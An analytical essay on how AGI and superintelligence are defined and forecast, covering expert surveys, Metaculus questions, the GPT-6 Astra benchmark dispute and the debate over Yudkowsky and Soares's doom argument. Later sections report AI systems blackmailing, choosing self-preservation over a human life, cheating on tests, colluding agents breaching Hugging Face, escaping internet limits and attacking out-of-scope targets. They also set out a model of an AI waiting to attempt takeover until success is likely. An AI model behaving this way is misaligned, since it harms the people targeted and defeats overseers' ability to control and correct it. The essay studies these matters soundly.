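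Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached a 50% probability in 2047 for automating all tasks, but not until 2116 for automating all occupations.

These dates should be nearly the same, because an occupation consists of tasks. One might object that a surgeon does more than a list of separate tasks, since she also decides what to do next and copes when something goes wrong. But those are tasks too. If machines can do every task that workers do, they can do every occupation, so for any year *t*

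P(every occupation by t) ≥ P(every task by t)

The date for occupations should therefore be the same or earlier, but it was 69 years later. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks in *AI Impacts Survey* whether respondents really expect to have AI that does everything better than people and then barely use it for several generations.

Grace and colleagues suggest several possible explanations for the gap but do not know what caused it. Only the task question told people to assume science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after people had named a job they thought would be among the last that machines could do. Some respondents may also have taken "occupation" to include more physical work than "task", or ignored the instruction to estimate when machines could replace workers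 and instead estimated when they would.

Physical work probably explains little of the gap. In the same survey, researchers expected AI to be able to install the wiring in a new house within 17 years, or by about 2040. When they named a job that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics. More likely, "every task" made people think of typical tasks, while the occupation question had just made them think of the hardest job they could imagine. If so, many of them had no settled date in mind, and the wording of the question influenced the date they gave.

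Even under the same definition, forecasts can differ depending on how the question is asked. Half the respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey named the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The rest gave probabilities for fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that do every task, people who named years put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which format gives more accurate answers, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight.

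The newest survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, dates from December 2024, although its results came out in September 2026. A Hungarian newspaper report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the survey's two main dates as 2042 and 2098.

| Survey | Every task, 50% chance | Every occupation, 50% chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
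| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap is shrinking but is still much larger than the shift in the task date. That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, and eight years of progress in AI have moved it by 19 years. According to Portfolio, the survey team still cannot fully explain the gap. The team also warns that the survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences. Only 10% of the people invited replied.

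One response to the gap is to pool the two questions. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* does this with the 2023 data and suggests reporting that the median expert gives full automation, of tasks or occupations, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This is a fairer summary than 2047 alone, but it doesn't show which date a researcher would keep after noticing that the two questions describe almost the same event.

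### Most jobs or every job

Whether a definition says "most" or "every" can also change a forecast date by decades. Suppose there are 100 occupations, and each year AI masters a tenth of those it has not yet mastered. After *t* years, 100 × 0.9ᵗ occupations remain.

| Occupations AI has mastered | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 50 | 7 years |
| 90 | 22 years |
| 99 | 44 years |

The same forecast of AI progress would put AGI about seven years away if AGI means AI that can do most jobs, but more than 44 years away if it means AI that can do every job.

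Surveys with different standards can therefore hide a change of opinion. In a survey from 2012 and 2013, reposted as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), Müller and Bostrom asked experts about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median expert expected an even chance of such machines between 2040 and 2050. The newest survey's date of 2042 falls within that range but refers to machines that beat human workers at every task, so experts now expect much more from AI by the 2040s than they did then.

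### Current forecasts and their wording

The forecasting website Metaculus avoids much of this vagueness by listing tests. For its question on the first "weakly general AI", one system has to do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test, in which it must convince judges in conversation that it is human, to the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize (a former competition for chatbots);
- score at least 90% on a set of sentences in which the meaning of a pronoun depends on common sense;
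- do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam;
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms of its first level in under 100 hours of play.

For the "first general AI system", the conversation lasts two hours and includes images and sound, and the judges try hard to expose the machine. The system must also assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, answer exam questions in many subjects and solve programming problems.

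The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a panel of experts every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025), sets a different standard. AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median probability of 80% that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If they do, the median year is 2050.

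| Event | Who decides whether it has happened | Median or 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI (July 2026) | Metaculus, from published results | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system (July 2026) | Metaculus, from published results | October 2032 |
| AI researchers, every task (December 2024) | Nobody | 2042 |
| Expert panel, every mainly non-physical occupation (spring 2026) | A majority of the panel | 2050, if before 2100 |
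| AI researchers, every occupation (December 2024) | Nobody | 2098 |

The dates span 70 years, but the forecasters are different people, so the wording can't account for all of this. The two Metaculus questions have about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters, probably with a large overlap, and the date for the question with stricter tests is four years later. New evidence had a smaller effect in *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI chooses promising experiments. *TasteVal* substitutes its result into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, which moves the model's median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. The paper calls this substitution naive. Even taken at face value, the change is less than half the four-year difference between the Metaculus questions.

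The panel's date of 2050 is also easy to misread. Someone who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so her overall 50% date must be later than 2050.

A precise test can still measure the wrong thing. The questions about "weakly general AI" and the first general AI system both require public evidence of one system's performance on a set of tests. A forecaster who says 2028 may therefore be partly predicting when somebody will test a system on *Montezuma's Revenge* under the required conditions. The expert panel's definition is closer to what most people want to know, but nobody has listed every non-physical occupation and a test for each, so the answer will depend on the panel members' opinions.

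### What a judge could do with definitions of AGI

Researchers have tried to define AGI in ways that are both meaningful and measurable. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proposed a scale in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2024). They rate a system by how well it performs across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills:

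| Level | Performance on most of the tasks |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the median skilled adult |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than every human |

Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT at the "emerging" level, so on their scale the lowest form of AGI already existed in 2023. Two people using the scale have to name a level, which makes them less likely to argue about different things. But a judge could not apply it yet, because Morris and colleagues deliberately left the list of tasks open. A judge who chose mostly exam questions could give the same system a higher level than one who chose projects lasting several months.

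*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI with the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence, including mathematics, vision, reasoning and the storage of long-term memories. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero on storing long-term memories.

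This is the easiest of these definitions for a judge to apply, because independent testers could follow the same list and compare their scores. But a high total can hide a serious gap. A system with full marks for nine abilities and none for storing memories would score 90%, but it couldn't learn a new job over several months as a human employee does. Weighting the abilities equally is also a judgment call, and companies can train their systems on whatever is in the list.

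A looser definition leaves each reader to judge whether a system meets it. In early October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said that AGI already existed and another 43.7% expected it within five years, while 3.9% thought it impossible. The sample is small, but the respondents all had access to the same published evidence about existing systems and still disagreed about whether AGI had arrived. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* takes this as a sign of disagreement about the definition. People who bet on AGI using this definition would probably disagree about who had won.

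### Definitions of superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defines superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the term for a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and "steering" (choosing actions that bring about a particular outcome). They exempt problems that leave little room to do better than humans, such as noughts and crosses, where a careful adult never loses.

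In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories describe superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. They want a ban on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that people can do so safely and controllably.

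A judge could use any of these three definitions to rule out a chess program, or to accept a machine that far outperformed every scientist, general and novelist at their own work. For systems between these extremes, the judge would have to decide how much better "greatly", "much" or "significantly" means, and which exceptions "virtually", "almost" and "essentially" allow. "All humans" is also ambiguous, because an AI could be better than every individual physicist and still achieve less than ten thousand of them working together.

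This vagueness matters more in some uses than in others. Garrett says only that superintelligence "vastly surpasses" human abilities, but his model of radio-silent civilisations depends on how fast their technology doubles, so he does not need a test for it. A ban requires much more precision, because a regulator has to decide whether to allow a system before anyone has built it. The regulator would need to know which designs or amounts of computing power are likely to produce a system that meets the definition.

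A very strong definition can also settle an argument in advance. Superintelligence could be defined as AI that beats all of humanity at every mental task, including planning a war, deceiving a guard and breaking into a computer network. It would then be true by definition that a superintelligence could outwit everyone who tried to stop it, and no experiment could count against that claim. Evidence could show only whether anyone is likely to build such an AI. The definition still leaves open whether the AI would want to harm anyone, which matters for Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that it would kill us all.

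A sceptic makes the reverse mistake by defining AI as a tool that does what its users tell it. By that definition, AI can't escape control, and if a system did escape, the sceptic could say it no longer counted as AI.

To avoid both mistakes, people can define a system by what it can do on particular tasks and treat its effects separately. Rosenberg and colleagues did roughly this when they defined powerful AI for the 2023 forecasting project. Both groups expected such AI by 2100, so their disagreement about catastrophe was clearly over what would happen after it arrived.

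### Super intelligence by executive order

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the US government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). He and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence the same day. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the accord as a one-page request that companies monitor their most advanced models, check the safeguards internally, hire outside auditors and put a board committee in charge.

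These commitments apply to companies that develop and deploy "frontier" models. No account of the accord mentions how capable a model must be to count as a super intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes Trump's reason for the name: "the word super is the best word of all and it's the simplest".

The order does not give a definition either. It gives the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose one for Congress to consider, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI*. Until Congress acts, the 2020 legal definition of artificial intelligence stands. It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans set, which is broad enough to include a spam filter.

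Federal agencies could therefore now call a spam filter "super intelligence". Nobody is likely to settle a forecast on that basis, but the change makes official statements harder to use as evidence. If a government report in 2027 said that "super intelligence" had spread through American industry, it might not be describing anything Bostrom would call superintelligence. A forecasting question that names the US government as the judge should specify which definition applies.

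### Whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI

OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the model might open the era of AGI, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. Much of the argument about the model concerned ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Players receive no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. Humans can solve all of the games, and when the foundation released them in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%.

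*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports two scores from the same day, which differ because of the harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its moves. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the information available to the model as it plays.

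The Next Web ran the headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (September 2026). The distinction matters when comparing Astra with a rival that scored 30% on the standard harness. It is a weaker objection to the claim that AI can now solve these games, because people also take notes during long tasks, and customers buy a model together with the software that makes it useful. But a forecast that AI would exceed 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026 would need to specify the harness, because that choice determines whether the forecast came true.

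OpenAI says Astra "saturates" the test, meaning there is almost no room left to improve. The ARC Prize Foundation says it is not claiming Astra is AGI. Both statements can be true, because the test is better at ruling out AGI than at confirming it. Since people can solve all of these games, a system with general human abilities should too, so a low score would be strong evidence against such abilities. A high score is less informative. If a system good at unfamiliar games but poor at most other work had a 50% chance of passing, a pass would at most double the odds of AGI relative to that alternative.

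The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, also disputed that Astra is AGI, as Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (September 2026). He had set out a standard of his own four years earlier, when he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet about what AI would be able to do by 2029. He named five tasks:

- explain what is happening in a film, including the characters' motives;
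- do the same for a novel;
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen;
- write over 10,000 lines of code without errors from an ordinary description;
- turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

Musk would win if AI managed at least three of Marcus's tasks. Marcus argued that one or two successes would not show that the intelligence was *general*. A near-perfect score on one set of games does not meet that standard, whichever harness is used. Some of his tasks still need a more exact test, such as how many kitchens the machine has to cook in, but he committed to them before the results were known.

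### When to change the test

Critics often accuse sceptics of redefining intelligence whenever a machine succeeds. In 1958 the AI pioneers Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to reach the core of human intellectual effort. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and most people decided that chess had not required general intelligence. If someone responds this way to every success and never names an achievement that would satisfy them, no machine's success could refute their view.

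But people were right to change their minds about chess. Newell and his colleagues had expected that a machine would need broad abilities to play chess well, but Deep Blue played well even though it could not hold a conversation or even play draughts. Its victory was better evidence about chess as a test than about how close machines were to human intelligence. Companies can also train a system on problems similar to those in a well-known test, so a score that once indicated a general ability no longer does.

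The ARC Prize Foundation openly revises its tests, introducing new versions as AI catches up with the old ones. ARC-AGI-3 is the third. François Chollet, who created the first version, has said that AGI will be here when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that definition, one such task would refute the claim that AGI is here, but nobody could fully confirm the claim, because someone might still think of a new task. A judge would need a rule for when to stop looking, such as after a group of paid test designers has spent a year without finding one.

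Popper's condition for rescuing a theory applies to these revisions too. A sceptic who says that Astra succeeded only because of some skill specific to games should predict which other tasks it will fail. The foundation published ARC-AGI-3 when AI could barely score on it, so OpenAI and its critics could have said beforehand what a score of 90% would mean. An interpretation that appears only after the result is much harder to trust. The same condition applies to an enthusiast who predicted a machine that could do every job and claims success when a machine can do half of them.

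Researchers can change the definition for future work without rescoring old forecasts. Metaculus keeps its question about "weakly general AI" open alongside the stricter one, although several of the weaker question's tests now look easy. A forecaster who chose an early date for the weaker question can still be right under its original criteria, even if by then nobody thinks that passing those tests amounts to general intelligence.

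## The dispute over whether "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" can be tested

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill every human being. Critics object that their theory predicts nothing that people could check before then. The argument has three main premises:

1. Training does not fix what an AI wants. Developers reward certain behaviour, but the preferences that form inside the AI are only loosely related to what they rewarded, and would almost certainly conflict with human survival.
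2. An AI much more capable than humans would win a conflict with them.
3. Safety methods have to work the first time an AI could win, because nobody would be left to correct a mistake.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI would kill people as a side effect of pursuing its own aims, not out of hatred. They support the first premise with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured animals that left many descendants, but someone who knew only that could not have predicted that humans would love ice cream or that peacocks would grow enormous tails.

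One objection is that an AI's preferences might be harmless even if we can't predict them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that many different goals could make an AI act friendly now, and that most of them would lead to disaster if a far more powerful AI pursued them hard. The claim about "most" goals is in effect a base rate without past cases, and it depends on which goals they count as possible and how much weight they give each one.

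### The charge of unfalsifiability

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about future superintelligence but none about earlier systems. They ask for evidence from existing models, not for an example of a hostile superintelligence, which would be unreasonable. They complain that the book's main chapter on the subject instead offers an 800-word conversation between two aliens and over 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company.

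Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of making their theory fit whatever happens. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that never came up in its training, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares regard a chatbot's friendliness as poor evidence of what it wants, because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone. She might be, but that is implausible without some specific reason to believe it.

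This comparison leaves out that chatbots are trained to be friendly. We trust the colleague partly because nobody made her bake cookies. If her employer had fired everyone who didn't bring them, we would learn much less about her character from them, though they still wouldn't be a reason to suspect her of murder. Similarly, a chatbot's trained friendliness is weak evidence that it is safe and no evidence that it is dangerous.

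The three critics founded Mechanize, a company that aims to "enable the automation of all valuable work in the economy". When Barnett and colleagues' essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader said that their connection to the company made the essay hard to read in good faith. One of the founders answered that he had been publicly sceptical about AI risk since at least 2023, before he had a company that could profit from that view. Another commenter pointed out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and relies on donors who fear AI. Both sides have a financial interest, so those interests don't help us decide who is right.

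### Falsifiable compared with what?

One reply to the charge of unfalsifiability is that a theory is unfalsifiable only relative to a rival. If a pessimist and an optimist expect the same products and occasional misbehaviour until superintelligence arrives, no earlier event can favour either theory. The optimist's theory is then as untested as the pessimist's, and an optimist who prefers his own is relying on his prior.

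Defenders of the charge keep to Popper's definition. They imagine three theories that tell the same elaborate story but end differently:

- **Theory X** concludes that the sky is green.
- **Theory Y** concludes that the sky is not green.
- **Theory Z** concludes that the sky could be green or not green.

Anyone can test X and Y by looking at the sky, but no colour would refute Z. By this definition, a theory can be unfalsifiable even if it has no rival. A theory of AI that allows for both friendly and unfriendly chatbots looks like Z.

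But someone who doubts Z usually has an alternative in mind, perhaps that Z is false and the sky is blue. If Z makes a blue sky and a green one equally likely, and the alternative makes blue certain, then seeing a blue sky halves the odds of Z relative to the alternative. So a vague theory can still become less likely relative to a rival whose riskier prediction turned out to be right. If optimists predicted that training would produce friendly chatbots, and pessimists said only that it might, then friendly chatbots are some evidence for the optimists' view.

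Yudkowsky has defended the shortage of near-term predictions by saying that endpoints are easier to predict than the path towards them. This is sometimes true. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute has an even chance of decaying in the next minute, but its chance of surviving for an hour is 0.5⁶⁰, or about one in 10¹⁸. However, a theory that supports a confident prediction about the endpoint usually also implies something about the path. Physicists know the atom's chances because they have studied huge numbers of atoms, and the same theory predicts that half of a large sample will decay in the first minute. Similarly, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky next month.

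Researchers at MIRI seem to have become more pessimistic over the years. If observations caused this, the researchers must have had expectations that could have turned out wrong. Some people who share their view reply that people can also learn by thinking, as mathematicians do, or by noticing flaws in other people's plans for safe AI. But expecting such plans to keep failing is a prediction too. If researchers developed a clear theory of how to make AI safe, it would count against the pessimists.

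### What the pessimists predicted

Defenders of the pessimists also reply to Barnett and colleagues that the pessimists did make risky predictions, when most people expected far less from AI. They say that about a decade ago, pessimists predicted that AGI would arrive within their lifetimes and that enthusiasm for AI would not collapse again, as it had in earlier "AI winters". The pessimists also expected that a single system would handle many kinds of task, that it would act as an agent instead of a passive tool, and that companies would race to build it at the expense of safety.

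The success of these predictions is evidence against people who expected no general-purpose agents, but not against optimists who predicted the same things. In the 1990s, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil forecast human-level AI for roughly the 2020s, and Kurzweil expected it to turn out well. The arrival of AI agents has a likelihood ratio of about 1 between Kurzweil's theory and Yudkowsky's, so it gives little reason to prefer either.

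Critics also point out that Yudkowsky was wrong to expect a small group to write a self-improving program, to think little of neural networks and to play down the importance of computing power. Defenders reply that he was partly right, because better algorithms are responsible for about half of recent progress. Even so, if a theory of intelligence led him to dismiss neural networks, we should be less confident when he uses it to predict what goals they will have.

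Duncan Sabien, who endorses the book, says that MIRI's predictions about current systems are coming true. He mentions unintended drives, deception, hacking and "brittle proxies", which are measures that stop tracking the real goal when an AI pursues them too hard. If he is right about what MIRI predicted, the theory does have implications for earlier systems.

But a commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay objects that AI researchers already knew about some of these problems. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), the researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point. In a 2004 experiment, a Lego robot that earned points for staying on a track drove along a straight stretch and then reversed over it. MIRI was founded after the first of these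 experiments, so it can take credit only for what it added to such examples.

Bets would have made each side's record clearer. A critic describes a failed attempt to agree on a bet with Soares, in a passage that Rob Bensinger, who works in communications at MIRI, quotes and disputes. Another person and Yudkowsky could agree only on a bet about when AI would master the International Mathematical Olympiad, which concerned the speed of progress rather than whether AI would turn on people.

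### Does training fix what an AI wants?

AI developers mostly train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network to improve its score on some measure. Barnett and colleagues argue that evolution is a poor analogy for this. Evolution could select only genes, which contain nothing that an animal learns during its life, while gradient descent directly adjusts whatever produces the behaviour. They consider human learning a better comparison. Children brought up in a culture where everyone thinks it wrong to lend money at interest will probably think so too.

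In a point-by-point reply to the essay, S.K. argues that this fails for extramarital sex, which people have often been taught to condemn and have had anyway. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum disputed the point about genes. The commenter argued that developers can adjust every number in a network, but in practice they choose a fairly simple measure of success and apply the same rule everywhere, and that those instructions would easily fit into a genome. The commenter seems right, because being able to adjust every number gives precise control only to someone who knows what each one does.

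Developers can reward something other than what they intend, and an AI can end up wanting something other than what they reward. The circling cyclist is an example of a badly chosen reward. It did exactly what the researchers rewarded, and they could have predicted this by thinking about the reward more carefully. Yudkowsky and Soares's first premise requires the stronger claim that the AI's preferences will also differ from the reward.

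Flattery by chatbots fits the simpler explanation. S.K. blames the flattery of one version of ChatGPT on a reward that favoured pleasing the user, although OpenAI's published rules forbid such behaviour. Kimi K2's developers instead trained it on tasks with checkable answers and on its own criticism. In an August 2025 investigation that S.K. cites, Kimi K2 encouraged delusions less often than any other model tested. It was also the least sycophantic model on a separate benchmark, where the next-best model flattered users more than twice as often, though Kimi marked its own answers on that benchmark. This is not a controlled experiment, because the models differ in many other ways, but it suggests that developers can change an AI's behaviour in a predictable direction by changing what they reward.

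Barnett and colleagues also point out that OpenAI's models became far better at following instructions between GPT-1 and GPT-5, as the company found and fixed problems. This is good evidence that training can produce the intended behaviour in ordinary use, but weaker evidence about what a model would do if it could ignore its developers, because none of these models could.

### Human drives or alien drives

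In an online appendix to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of evidence that AI has "alien drives". Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and scheming. In a fictional scenario that Anthropic constructed, several models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks, Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler", an update made ChatGPT extremely sycophantic, and chatbots drove some users to delusion or suicide. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast their theory with the view that it is easy to make AI nice.

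Barnett and colleagues reply that these behaviours are all distinctly human, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. They conclude that the evidence favours "human drives", and add that such behaviour is rare.

S.K. finds some AI behavior less familiar. Grok started calling itself MechaHitler after being instructed not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them, an instruction that would not have that effect on an ordinary person. S.K. also mentions GPT-4o's persistent references to spirals, which some Claude models seem to share. People have struggled to explain these references, and developers do not appear to have rewarded them.

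The two sides are comparing alien drives with different rivals. This table gives a rough comparison, in words because neither Barnett and colleagues nor S.K. give probabilities:

| Observation | If AI is easy to make nice | If AI has human drives | If AI has alien drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail and letting people die, in tests | Unlikely | Quite likely | Quite likely |
| Cheating and flattery | Unlikely if developers choose rewards well | Likely | Likely |
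| Grok's "MechaHitler" episode | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Somewhat unlikely |
| An obsession with spirals | Unlikely | Unlikely | Somewhat more likely |
| Millions of helpful conversations | Very likely | Likely | Likely if cooperation suits the AI |

Most of the bad behaviour is evidence against the idea that AI is easy to make nice, but it is weak evidence about whether an AI's drives are human or alien. Language models learn from human writing, so even an AI with strange goals would probably pursue them in ways that look human. The spirals are better evidence for alien drives because people do not usually behave like that, but nobody seems to have predicted them.

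Human drives would not make AI safe either. S.K. suggests that controlling AI with human drives could be as hard as stopping the Germans from supporting Nazism would have been. Barnett and colleagues respond that Yudkowsky and Soares favour making humans more intelligent, and so should accept superintelligent AI that is morally similar to humans. But an enhanced human would keep most human instincts, and S.K. doubts that one such person could replace everybody else, though many AI systems with the same goals might be able to.

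A forum commenter called the whole question a red herring, because any sufficiently powerful agent with preferences that others don't share would be dangerous. Another reader replied that this is no longer Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. If AI turned out to have human drives, their first premise would be wrong, although their conclusion might still follow from a different premise.

Some people complain that the case for AI doom is unfalsifiable because its supporters propose a new route to disaster whenever someone rules one out. One answer is that an aeroplane can also crash for many reasons, and engineers can check them one at a time. This answer is fair as long as the supporters lower their estimate of the risk whenever they rule out a route, because an estimate that never falls was not really based on those routes.

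The optimists, too, need to say what evidence would count against their view. Barnett and colleagues do not say what behaviour they would count as alien. They dismiss strange responses to prompts designed to confuse a model, because they see no reason to think that a superintelligence would face such prompts. A forum commenter complains that sceptics ask for demonstrations of dangerous behaviour and then dismiss them as artificial. Optimists can avoid this accusation by saying before an experiment which results would worry them.

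### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

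Grace had suggested in 2022 that AI agents might become common without trying to control more than their tasks required. These incidents count against that suggestion, and against the idea that AI is easy to make nice. They are weaker evidence that AI has alien drives. METR concluded that the agents' actions at Hugging Face seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test's scorer worked. We would expect this from systems trained to get high scores, so someone who knew about the circling cyclist might have predicted it as readily as Yudkowsky and Soares.

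The number of agents involved in the Hugging Face incident is harder to dismiss. S.K. argues that superintelligent humans would struggle to agree on a plan and carry it out together, but that AI systems would be much better at this. The incident makes that more plausible, since hundreds of agents cooperated without permission. The incident would be stronger evidence for a takeover if agents with different tasks had cooperated on a goal that none of their tasks involved.

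In September the UK AI Security Institute reported a more controlled test, described in The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. With some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off, an early version of Astra completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have been more inclined to attack, or it may only have been better at completing attacks. To tell which, we would need to know how often each model tried. Only an increase in attempts would support the claim that more capable AI is harder to keep within its instructions.

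### Would a superintelligence win?

When asked how a superintelligence would defeat humanity, believers in this outcome often reply that nobody could predict the method without being as intelligent as it is. They give the example of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. You can't predict its moves, but you can be almost certain that it will beat you.

We can be so sure about chess because players have a long record of games. The rating system turns this record into an expected score, where *d* is the difference between two players' ratings:

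expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

Under the Elo formula, a player rated 800 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 0.99. We have no comparable rating for a conflict between AI and humanity.

Chess also has two players with opposite aims, equal armies and rules that define a win. A superintelligence might not want to fight humanity. There might be several of them, with different goals, and some might side with people. An AI could also "win" by acquiring more resources than humans without killing anyone. The analogy supports the second premise only if we have other reasons to expect the AI and humanity to be on opposite sides of a conflict.

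Even then, the outcome depends on the starting position. Stockfish loses to a grandmaster if it starts with too few pieces. At the start of a conflict, humans would control the factories, power stations and armies. Over time an AI might gain control of these, or persuade people to hand them over, but believers have to argue for this rather than assume it from the AI's intelligence.

A second analogy concerns flight. Centuries before anyone built an aeroplane, Leonardo da Vinci could infer from birds that heavy objects can fly. Similarly, human intelligence suggests that machines could be intelligent, and living cells suggest that very small machines are possible. These are good reasons to think that an AI could have abilities we lack, but they don't show that those abilities would be enough to defeat everyone.

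Researchers could partly test the premise by simulating conflicts between AI and human teams. They could let the humans start with more money, information or computers, and measure how large an advantage they needed to win. The premise would become more plausible if that advantage grew quickly with each generation of AI, and less plausible if it stopped growing. A simulation might still leave out the strategy that a superintelligence would use, so it could not completely refute the premise.

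### One attempt or many

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that engineers can test their ideas only before an AI is strong enough to kill everyone, and that the ideas must then work on an AI with that strength. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the divide will be so sharp. They expect AI to pass through a stage in which it can resist control in some situations but not others, much as Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but cannot take over the world. During that stage, people could observe problems and correct them, as they did with cars and planes.

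Yudkowsky and Soares answer the point about gradual progress with an analogy of their own. If you tried to enslave dragons, it would hardly matter how slowly they grew, because they would all turn on you once they matured. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer. This is true, but the analogy identifies a real problem. Slow growth gives people time, but it gives them useful warnings only if the dragons misbehave while they are small.

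Suppose that an AI wants to take over, that success is worth *W* to it and that continuing to wait is worth *S*. If it tries and fails, people will shut it down, which is worth nothing to it. With a chance *p* of success, it should try only if

pW > S

If waiting is worth 90% as much as success, the AI should wait until its chance of success is above 90%. That chance could rise slowly from zero to 90% without anyone seeing a failed attempt. Responding to the claim that nobody catches AI plotting to kill people, S.K. similarly argues that no current model could survive on its own or take over, so it would have nothing to gain by trying.

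If this is right, the absence of plots is weak evidence for either side. But an AI can misjudge its chances and act too early. If 50 different systems each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one premature attempt would be 92%. Copies of one model would tend to make the same mistake, so the real figure might be much lower. The more varied AI systems there are, the more surprising it would be if all of them were hostile and none tried too early.

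The incidents in 2026 support part of the case for learning by trial and error. The agents acted before they were capable of taking over, and people found out, but others noticed before the company that deployed them did. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until 20 July. OpenAI then paused some of its training. In September another agent got past the limits on its internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

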